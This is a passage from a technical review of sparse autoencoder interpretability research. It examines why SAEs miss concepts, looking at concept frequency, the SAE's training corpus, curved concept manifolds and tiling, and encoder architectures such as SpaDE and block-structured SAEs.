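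They then compared frequencies for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose names with few other meanings and counted them in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had latents and rare ones mostly didn't. For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below one over the number of live latents:

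| Nominal latents | Live latents | One over live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, by which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. If an SAE represents the $n$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. This would explain why the threshold falls as SAEs grow, but not why it is so close to $1/n$.

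If the relationship continues to hold, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Making the concept more common in the SAE's training data would take far less compute, but it would work only if the relationship depends on the concept's frequency in that data.

### Two training sets with the same frequencies

Templeton and colleagues point out that their results can't show whether the SAEs missed the rare elements or Sonnet lacked them. They trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so an element that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Sonnet may have represented the rare elements well, while the SAE's training data contained too few examples of them. Or Sonnet's own training data may have contained too few examples for it to form a direction for them, in which case the SAE missed nothing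 and extra SAE data wouldn't help.

A crossed ablation would separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly divide a few hundred concepts into sets A and B, then train one model on text where A is common and B is rare, and another on text with the frequencies reversed. They would prepare two SAE training corpora in the same way and train an SAE for each of the four pairings of model and corpus.

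| Model's training data | SAE's training data | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common | A common | Common in both | Rare in both |
| A common | B common | Common only for the model | Common only for the SAE |
| B common | A common | Common only for the SAE | Common only for the model |
| B common | B common | Rare in both | Common in both |

Every concept appears under all four conditions, so differences in difficulty between concepts cancel out. Let $y_{ms}$ be the share of concepts with a latent, where $m$ is 1 if the concept is common in the model's data and $s$ is 1 if it is common in the SAE's data. The effect of the SAE's data is $y_{11} - y_{10}$ for concepts common in the model's data, and the effect of the model's data is $y_{11} - y_{01}$ for concepts common in the SAE's data. Templeton and colleagues could observe only the equivalents of $y_{11}$ and $y_{00}$.

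If only $y_{11}$ is high, a concept must be common in both the model's and the SAE's training data for the SAE to learn it. If $y_{10}$ is high, SAEs can learn a concept from few examples once the model represents it well. Probes on both models would show whether a rare concept that has no latent is also missing from the activations.

None of the studies discussed below runs the full experiment. Most keep the model fixed and change only the SAE's training data. The closest trains SAEs on every combination of two model versions and two corpora, but doesn't control how often individual concepts appear.

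### How much data an SAE needs

Adding training text usually gives an SAE more distinct activations and also trains it for longer. Koriagin and colleagues varied these two factors separately. With 1.28 billion training tokens in total, 20 million distinct activations were enough to bring a 16k SAE within 0.005 of its best explained variance, and 160 million were enough for a 128k SAE.

They describe the value of repetition with an effective number of activations,

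$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct activations and $R$ is the number of times the SAE sees each one again. The first few repetitions are nearly as good as new data, but even unlimited repetition is worth no more than $1 + R^*$ times the original set. In their fit, $R^*$ falls by about 30% each time the width doubles, so wider SAEs benefit less from repetition.

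An SAE with near-best reconstruction may still not have learned rare concepts. The rare concept described earlier contributed about one part in 100,000 of the variance, so with a tolerance of 0.005, the SAE could miss around 500 concepts like it.

#### Matching latents across amounts of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the latents themselves. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using the activations from 500 million tokens of text or from a random 1%, 5% or 10% of those tokens (5, 25 or 50 million).

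Reconstruction quality levelled off early. The measure of preserved model performance runs from 0, when an activation is replaced with zeros, to 1. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, which fix the average number of active latents across a batch, the 500M versions scored only 0.007 higher than the 5M versions and 0.002 higher than the 50M versions. But replacing an activation with zeros is so damaging that almost any reasonable SAE scores close to 1.

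They also paired each latent in a smaller-data SAE with one in the 500M SAE, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with the SAEs' encoder weights and once with the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as having a counterpart if both methods gave it the same partner, and as a strict match if both similarities also exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

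| Training tokens | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, counterpart | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Strict matches were still becoming more common at 50 million tokens, though reconstruction had almost stopped improving by then. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while its individual latents are still changing, so a latent that seems to be missing might still appear with more training.

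However, it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from data alone. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps and that they used each selected activation once. These can't both be true with their batch size of 2,048, because a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. If they made one pass, the 5M SAEs trained for a hundredth as many steps as the 500M SAEs, and the ReLU versions stopped before the sparsity penalty finished its 5,000-step warm-up. If they fixed the steps, the 5M SAEs trained on each activation about 100 times.

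The percentages should also be compared with the match between two SAEs that have the same training data, since these can differ if they start from different random weights. A pair of 500M SAEs with different seeds would provide that baseline, but the matching results compare the smaller-data SAEs only with the 500M reference. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different seeds and 100 million tokens each. At the same threshold of 0.7, 39 to 42% of the dictionary vectors matched. This is only a rough guide, because they used another layer and didn't compare encoders. But if the baseline for Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs is also around 40%, a 29% match is nearly three quarters of it.

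Shared starting weights could also raise the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights. Some latents may match because they barely changed during training.

Their theorem shows why more data may not be enough. The latents of a reduced-data SAE and a full-data SAE become identical as both datasets grow, but only under several conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, their losses must converge to the same average over all possible data, and training must find the optimum. All optimal SAEs must also have the same latents, apart from their order. This last condition fails if two different dictionaries are equally good, in which case more data can't determine which one training will find.

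#### When more data makes a concept harder to find

Training SAEs on more data did not consistently improve probes on the single best latent. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, probe accuracy averaged 0.018 higher with 500M training tokens than with 5M. But for a 65k BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, with 160 latents active at a time, accuracy fell from 0.738 at 5M tokens to 0.646 at 500M.

Absorption may be part of the reason. In the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the absorption score was 0.098 higher at 500M tokens than at 5M. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption in their 32k and 64k SAEs rose with the number of distinct activations, even when total training was held constant. With more varied data, an SAE may learn separate latents for more of a concept's specific cases, so the general concept could seem to disappear because the SAE had more data.

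The choice of activations matters as well as the number. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. In the 5M samples from Gemma-2-2B, activations were 29% longer on average than in a random sample. Language models' descriptions of latents predicted their activity better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. No sampling method did consistently better on single-latent probes, so more varied activations didn't reliably make known concepts easier to find.

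### Chat text and web text

The refusal direction mentioned earlier provides a more direct test of what the SAE's data contain. It comes from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat and is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The researchers trained two SAEs on this model, each with 32,768 latents and each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large general text corpus, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They put both corpora into the model's chat format and used the same training settings for both SAEs.

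Replacing the activations with their reconstructions gives the reconstructed direction

$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar{z}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{\text{harmless}}\right).$$

The chat-text SAE's version was much closer to $r$. The researchers then ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activation differed between the two kinds of instruction, kept the top $k$, and used least squares to find the combination of their dictionary vectors closest to $r$. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE.

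The chat model's activations therefore contained a direction that this SAE design could capture, and the web-text SAE had scattered or lost it. Better reconstruction of the chat format probably doesn't explain the result, because both sets of instructions use that format and the subtraction removes what they share. A third SAE, trained on only 100 million tokens of instructions, also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE did, so the amount of training data doesn't explain it either.

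To compare the effects of the model and the corpus, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. The corpus therefore mattered more than the model, even though the refusal direction always came from the chat model.

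There was only one SAE for each combination, so the results don't show how much random variation there is. On chat text, the chat model's web-text SAE also averaged more active latents (75) than its chat-text SAE (57). More active latents should help reconstruction, so this difference doesn't directly explain the web-text SAE's failure, but L0, the average number of active latents, also affects how concepts mix. Training both SAEs at several matched values of L0 would show whether the result holds.

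#### Changing the model and the text in turn

The small difference between the two models may be specific to Qwen. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then measured reconstruction as they changed the model and the text:

| Model supplying activations | Text | Typical change in FVU from the previous row |
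|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | — |
| Base | Chat | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Chat | Another 2 to 3% higher |

Here too, the text mattered more than the model. But the experiment didn't include the chat model on web text, so we can't tell whether the order of the changes matters. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If the same is true of Qwen1.5, its base and chat models may be unusually similar, and the refusal experiment would understate the effect of the model.

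SAEs trained on the chat models with chat text did about 9% better than the transferred SAEs, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. The two groups of SAEs differ in both the model and the data they were trained on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing latents activate and creates few new concepts. Their reconstruction of a refusal direction gives some reason to doubt this. In Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the best combination of 64 latents from the web-text SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, which leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. They allowed only positive coefficients, so the figure isn't comparable with the Qwen result. The unexplained part might be new to the chat model, or it might have been in the base model already but had no latent in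 the SAE. Repeating the reconstruction with an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text would help distinguish these possibilities.

### SAEs for specialised text

Specialised corpora allow similar tests for other concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) report the comparison with the most closely matched training. They started with a general SAE on Gemma 2B, searched a web corpus for passages similar to a small sample of physics papers, and continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The control was the same general SAE, trained further on the full web corpus.

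At the same L0, the physics SAE preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text. Its latents also covered more rare words. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent's dictionary vector promoted most strongly in the model's output. Coverage is a useful indirect sign, but it doesn't test whether the latent activates when the corresponding concept is present.

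Muhamed and colleagues also changed the effective frequency of rare concepts without changing the text. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but they tried minimising

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on activation $i$. A large $t$ gives badly reconstructed activations much more weight. They report that this improved the detection of rare concepts, at some cost in precision. For diagnosing a missing latent, the method would avoid changing the corpus, but it also gives more weight to noisy activations that no sparse dictionary can reconstruct well.

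*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* used the second-SAE method described earlier, in which a small SAE learns the error that a frozen general SAE leaves on specialised text. Each small SAE had 1,024 latents, trained on a billion tokens, and added about five active latents per token. For a general SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, explained variance changed as follows:

| Test text | General SAE | With the small SAE |
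|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 |

Extra latents and a higher L0 would improve reconstruction somewhat whatever the training data. The last row suggests that this isn't the main reason for the improvement, because the new latents rarely activated on general text. A stronger control would be to train another 1,024 latents on the general SAE's errors on general text, then test them on the specialised text.

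Retraining the entire general SAE on UN debates, with the number of latents fixed, raised its explained variance on the debates to 0.850 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. The SAE lost much of what it had learned before, so a concept that gains a latent after a change of corpus may have displaced another concept.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* found that clinical SAEs explained more variance than general ones, but its comparison is less closely matched. The general SAEs came from a separate training run with billions of tokens, while the clinical SAEs were trained on 49 million. The paper also doesn't describe a separate test set for the variance results, so some of the improvement may come from testing on the training text. A fairer baseline would be an SAE trained with the same code on 49 million tokens of general text, with both SAEs tested on new clinical text.

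The clinical SAEs had plausible medical latents, including one for infectious mononucleosis whose description predicted its activity on test examples with an $F_1$ of 1.00. The corresponding examples from a general SAE included latents for "often" and for forms of "get". These examples were selected, and the general SAE wasn't searched for each clinical concept. A direct test would be to choose the concepts in advance and look for the best latent for each in both SAEs.

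### Training on text that the model wrote

Cho and colleagues suspected that external text can contain material the studied model doesn't handle well, and that SAEs trained on it then learn latents that are uninformative about the model. So they used training text that the model itself generated from only its start-of-text token.

On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents matched between two random seeds when the SAEs were trained on text the model generated, compared with 13 to 22% when they were trained on each of three sets of instructions. On Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text had almost no advantage over two of the three sets. Ordinary web text usually gave more matches than the model's own text, so training on self-generated text is not a general solution to unstable latents.

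They also counted "fake features", latents active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer in five of seven models. But this count may include latents that capture real structure, like the dense latents Sun and colleagues studied. The new SAEs also did best in 12 of 18 classification comparisons. These tests used the entire reconstruction or code, so they don't show whether a particular concept had a latent.

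The approach has a more basic limitation for rare concepts: if a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, concepts that were rare there will also be rare in the text it generates. The SAE's data then resemble the model's data even more closely, which recreates the confound in Templeton and colleagues' experiment. The generated text can also be less varied than the training data. In Gemma 2B's sample, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token.

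### Latents that narrow data create

A specialised corpus makes the target concept more common, but it also changes which concepts occur together. This change can lead an SAE to learn latents that it wouldn't learn from broader text.

The equation for a new latent's benefit extends to a composed latent. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are perpendicular, have strength 1 and already have their own latents. A composed latent along $w_1 + w_2$ can represent both at once. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and ideal codes, this lowers the loss by 0.107 each time the concepts occur together. A latent for an unlearned third concept of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.81 per occurrence. An SAE with room for only one more latent will therefore learn the composed latent if the combination is more than about 7.6 times as common as the third concept.

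| Corpus | Concepts 1 and 2 together | Concept 3 | Ratio | Better use of the next latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 in 10,000 tokens | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | Concept 3 |
| Specialised | 1 in 100 tokens | 1 in 4,000 | 40 | Concepts 1 and 2 combined |

Concept 3 is five times as common in the specialised corpus, but the SAE trained on that corpus learns a latent for the combination instead. The specialised SAE could then have latents for "fracture of the femur" and "fracture of the wrist" but none for a rarer disease. If two concepts always appear together in a corpus, training gives the SAE no incentive to learn separate latents for them.

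An SAE can also lack a latent for a general concept because the concept is present throughout its training data. If every passage is about medicine, the component of the activation for "medical text" is nearly constant, and the SAE can store it in the decoder bias without using a latent. An SAE trained on medical text may therefore have good latents for individual diseases but none for medicine.

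*Resurrecting the Salmon* argues that specialised training reduces splitting and absorption. Its evaluations cover reconstruction, error and the interpretability of latents, but don't directly measure splitting or absorption. Researchers could measure them by checking whether the specialised SAE needs more latents to detect a general clinical concept, such as infection, than a general SAE of the same width and L0 does.

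An SAE can also overfit a small corpus. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their 9,200-token sample of physics papers, results improved on other papers but got worse on physics questions in an instruction format. The SAE had probably adapted to the layout or style of the papers as well as their subject. The clinical corpus in *Resurrecting the Salmon* has a similar weakness, since about 183,000 of its 195,000 examples are multiple-choice questions from one collection of medical entrance exams.

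Replacing only the passages that contain the target concept avoids many of these problems. The corpus then keeps the same length, style and mix of other subjects, and researchers can test several frequencies of the concept, such as none, one token in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. If a latent appears above some frequency and also detects the concept in a different format, it is unlikely to be a side effect of specialised text. The test inputs should also pair the concept with others it rarely appears with in the training data, because a latent that represents a combination of concepts will often fail to activate on them.

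## Concepts that are not single directions

Better training data helps only if an SAE can represent the concept. A standard SAE assigns each latent one direction, but some concepts occupy several.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the seven days as points in order around a circle. Each day has two coordinates, roughly $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle on the circle.

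A concept is multi-dimensional if it needs more than one coordinate. It is curved if its values lie on a curve or a bent surface within the space those coordinates span. A circle is both, while a flat disk is multi-dimensional but not curved. Researchers often call such shapes concept manifolds.

Any two unrelated concepts span a plane, so the definition needs a rule for telling one two-dimensional concept from two one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a concept reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each could be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because each value of $\cos\theta$ allows at most two values of $\sin\theta$, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.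 Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close they come. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles to compute which day comes a given number of days after another.

A ReLU SAE can reconstruct every point on a circle with four latents, one for each direction along two axes. But the sparsity penalty favours more. If $n$ equally spaced latents share the circle, and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly, the values in the code add up to an average of

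$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

for a circle of radius 1. This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each extra latent makes the penalty slightly smaller, so training can cover the circle with many narrow latents, which researchers call tiling.

An SAE might therefore have one latent for each day and none for "day of the week". It would also have one latent for each day if the studied model stored the days along seven perpendicular directions, but the dictionary vectors would differ. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 if they are evenly spaced on a circle and 0 if they are perpendicular.

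### How a common curve can crowd out rare concepts

Tiling also affects concepts that have nothing to do with the circle, because every latent on the circle is one fewer for something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a problem. They assume that each latent serves one concept and that concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss is then a sum over concepts,

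$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where concept $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ latents. They also assume two power laws. Frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ from the most common concept to the rarest, and the loss on each concept falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation follows in four steps:

1. One more latent for concept $i$ reduces the loss by about $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$.
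2. In the best allocation this gain is equal for all concepts, since otherwise moving a latent would help. So $n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ and $\kappa$ is a constant.
3. The rarest concept to get a latent has $n_i = 1$. If it is number $D$ in the list, then $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$, and $D$ is also the number of concepts found.
4. The latents add up to $N = \kappa \sum_{i \le D} i^{-\gamma}$.

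If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum in step 4 grows in proportion to $D^{1-\gamma}$. The number of concepts found is then proportional to the width $N$.

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. This makes $\kappa$ proportional to $N$, so

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many latents capture only 5.4 times as many concepts. The share of latents that capture a new concept approaches zero as the SAE grows.

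The total loss follows a power law in both cases, with exponent $\alpha$ in the first and $\beta$ in the second. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't show which case applies.

A single curved concept can leave rare concepts without a latent, even when each of those has its own direction. Michaud and colleagues simulated an ideal allocation of latents in which the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed only one latent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

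#### Whether this happens in practice

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody knows either for a real model. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But frequencies in their model fall with exponent $1+\alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative $\alpha$ would be the harmless case, but heavy tiling would also produce a shallow slope, because it divides a common concept's inputs among many latents.

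The estimate of $\beta$ comes from SAEs trained on artificial shapes. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ at about 0.05. A $\beta$ this low would cause the problem for almost any positive $\alpha$.

The result changed when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be strongly or weakly present. With distances from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation more realistic and say the early plateau is probably the strongest argument against the harmful case, but they leave open which case holds in practice.

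The encoder's shape probably explains the plateau. A ReLU latent activates on one side of a flat boundary. If that boundary lies 0.9 from the origin along the latent's direction, the latent activates within 26° of that direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Latents that each cover a narrow arc at one radius therefore cover a wider arc, or none, at another. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both have flat boundaries. A TopK latent activates only if it ranks among the k largest, so TopK SAEs might still tile shapes whose radius varies.

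### Tiling in language models

If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional shape, many of their dictionary vectors would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such vectors in Gemma Scope. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had many more nearly parallel pairs, though some may be duplicates.

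Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line when it continues text with a fixed line width. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest a single direction. Replacing only those six dimensions with the values for another count changed where the model broke the line.

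Ten latents tile this curve, each covering a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. They come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Crosscoders of three different sizes tiled the curve in nearly the same way, which is evidence that a larger crosscoder does not keep dividing this curve more finely, although some latents did split by line width.

For standard SAEs, the broadest test comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish three outcomes:

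- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and activates together on every point.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents share the shape, and no small group accounts for it.

The first experiment used TopK SAEs trained on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, with four present at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer could be active, and dilution occurred when many more could. So even when a standard SAE can capture a curved concept, the sparsity setting affects whether it does.

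They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group reconstructed. The score kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For years, for example, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone looking for a single "year" latent would find none, although the SAE's code contains the year.

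Researchers can look for such groups among existing latents. Engels and colleagues found the circles by clustering dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity did not separate the latents for colours, days and temperature, but measures of which latents activate together or exclude one another did. That comparison used only three latents per concept. The same approach also found a group nobody had labelled in advance, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

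### What each architecture assumes

The other option is to change the SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE encoder assumes a particular geometry of concepts, because its nonlinearity limits the regions where a latent can activate.

| Architecture | Region where a latent activates | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Separable from other concepts by a flat boundary |
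| TopK | A set of cones, shaped by competition between latents | Separable by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | The neighbourhood of a point | Separable by distance |

SpaDE, the sparsemax distance encoder, is their own design. Each latent $i$ has a prototype $W_i$, a point in activation space, and the code is

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda\,\|x - W_i\|^2.$$

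Sparsemax returns the closest vector to $v$ whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Most entries are usually zero, but the number of active latents can differ between inputs. $\lambda$ sets how sharply the latents compete.

Suppose three equally common concepts lie along one direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU latent that activates on the middle concept must also activate on at least one of the others, so its $F_1$ score can't exceed 0.67. A linear probe for the middle concept has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. SpaDE with $\lambda = 1$ and a prototype at each distance gives the middle concept the code (0, 1, 0), which identifies it perfectly.

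#### Four tests

Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE on four kinds of data.

The first was a set of two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an $F_1$ of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no line could separate. SpaDE reached 1 on both, and TopK did fairly badly on both.

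The second used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at $k = 8$. The other three designs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

For the third test, they trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had an $F_1$ of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and the best sparsity differed between parts of speech.

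The last test used DINOv2 activations for ten image classes. SpaDE had the best single latent for every class, with an $F_1$ of 1 for four of them: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Each SAE had only 200 latents, fewer than the number of activation dimensions, so the ranking may not hold for the much wider SAEs in common use.

All the tests also favour SpaDE by allowing only one of the concepts to be present at a time, whereas language model activations usually combine several. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five standard designs.

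Bhalla and colleagues explain that SpaDE's prototypes stay close to the data, so when an activation contains both a day and a month, the nearest prototype represents that pair. Covering every pair would take 84 prototypes, whereas an SAE that adds directions could use 7 latents for the days and 12 for the months. They also prove that when two such concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and always occur together, prototypes that cover the combined data can't lie close to either concept alone. Switching to SpaDE can therefore reveal a concept that is separated from others by distance, but it can also hide one that usually occurs in combination with others.

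### Blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) still represent an activation as a sum, but they replace single directions with blocks of $b$ dictionary vectors. The SAE keeps the $k$ blocks whose codes have the largest norm. A code's norm shows how strongly the concept is present, and its individual values show where on the concept's shape the activation lies. Unlike ordinary latents, these values can be negative.

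On artificial sums of known shapes, the best-matching block reconstructed an average of 93 to 97% of the variance in each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. If the scoring treats one ordinary latent as a block, that latent can explain at most a quarter of the variance of an evenly covered circle, even when the whole SAE reconstructs the circle perfectly.

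The same experiment shows how inference can hide a concept. A method called MFA learns subspaces but treats each activation as belonging to only one of them, and it recovered 38% of the variance. Summing the contributions of the subspaces it had already learned raised this to 88%.

In InceptionV1, researchers had earlier found neurons, and later SAE latents, that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single 16-dimensional block was active at every orientation and reconstructed them all as one closed loop. The SAE latents were therefore pieces of a larger structure, and the SAE, not the model, was the reason there was no general "curve orientation" latent.

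In the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact description of the activations, even after counting the bits needed to store the dictionary. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. But a block could hold either one true multi-dimensional concept or a few separate concepts that often occur together. The reducibility tests from Engels and colleagues could help distinguish the two cases.

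These results complement the scaling results from Zaher and colleagues, which linked curvature to slow improvement with width but didn't identify individual concepts.

### Using neighbouring patches

Image models raise a different problem. A standard SAE's loss stays the same if someone shuffles an image's patches, so training has no reason to prefer a latent that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered parts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes this as an assumption that patches are independent. The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$, and adds a penalty proportional to

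$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbouring patches. A second penalty discourages the local part from varying smoothly.

The paper compares matched SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. Spatial-SAE matched the true concepts better in 86% of comparisons for ReLU, 99% for JumpReLU, and 100% for TopK and BatchTopK. Spatial-SAE also adds a second code, but removing only the spatial penalties lowered $F_1$ by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the penalties account for some of the gain.

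On DINOv2, the researchers divided the $F_1$ score of the best latent for each labelled class by that of a linear probe. For TopK, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, so even the better SAE fell well short of the probe. This measure suits the question of missing latents because the probe shows how much of the concept a linear method can recover.

Reconstruction got worse at the same time, mostly in fine detail that varies from patch to patch, so here too the SAE with the lower error had the worse latents.

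### What an architecture swap proves

An architecture swap changes the SAE but leaves the studied model and its activations the same. If the new SAE has a latent or block that reliably detects the concept on held-out inputs, the activations already contained the concept, and the first SAE missed it or spread it over several latents. As with a change of training data, finding such a latent or block is stronger evidence than a successful linear probe.

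This argument requires both SAEs to receive the same activation, but Spatial-SAE computes a patch's smooth code from the neighbouring patches and leaves out the patch itself. If it detects "grass" at a patch where a standard SAE does not, the information may exist only in the neighbours. Running a probe on the patch's own activation would show whether the information is there too.

Finding the concept with a new SAE architecture doesn't prove that the first architecture was at fault. The new SAE may have had a better learning rate, more active latents or more directions. An SAE with 1,000 blocks of three directions has 3,000 dictionary vectors, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary SAE with 3,000 latents and a similar number active. Researchers should also tune each design separately and apply the same search to both, including a search for groups of latents in the ordinary SAE. Otherwise,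 they can't tell whether the ordinary SAE lost the concept or split it across several latents.

Matching individual latents between SAE architectures can exaggerate their differences. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the dictionary vectors of different architectures on Llama-3.1-8B. When they instead compared the codes for points on one manifold, such as the years, the architectures agreed closely, so the SAEs had divided the same manifold in different ways.

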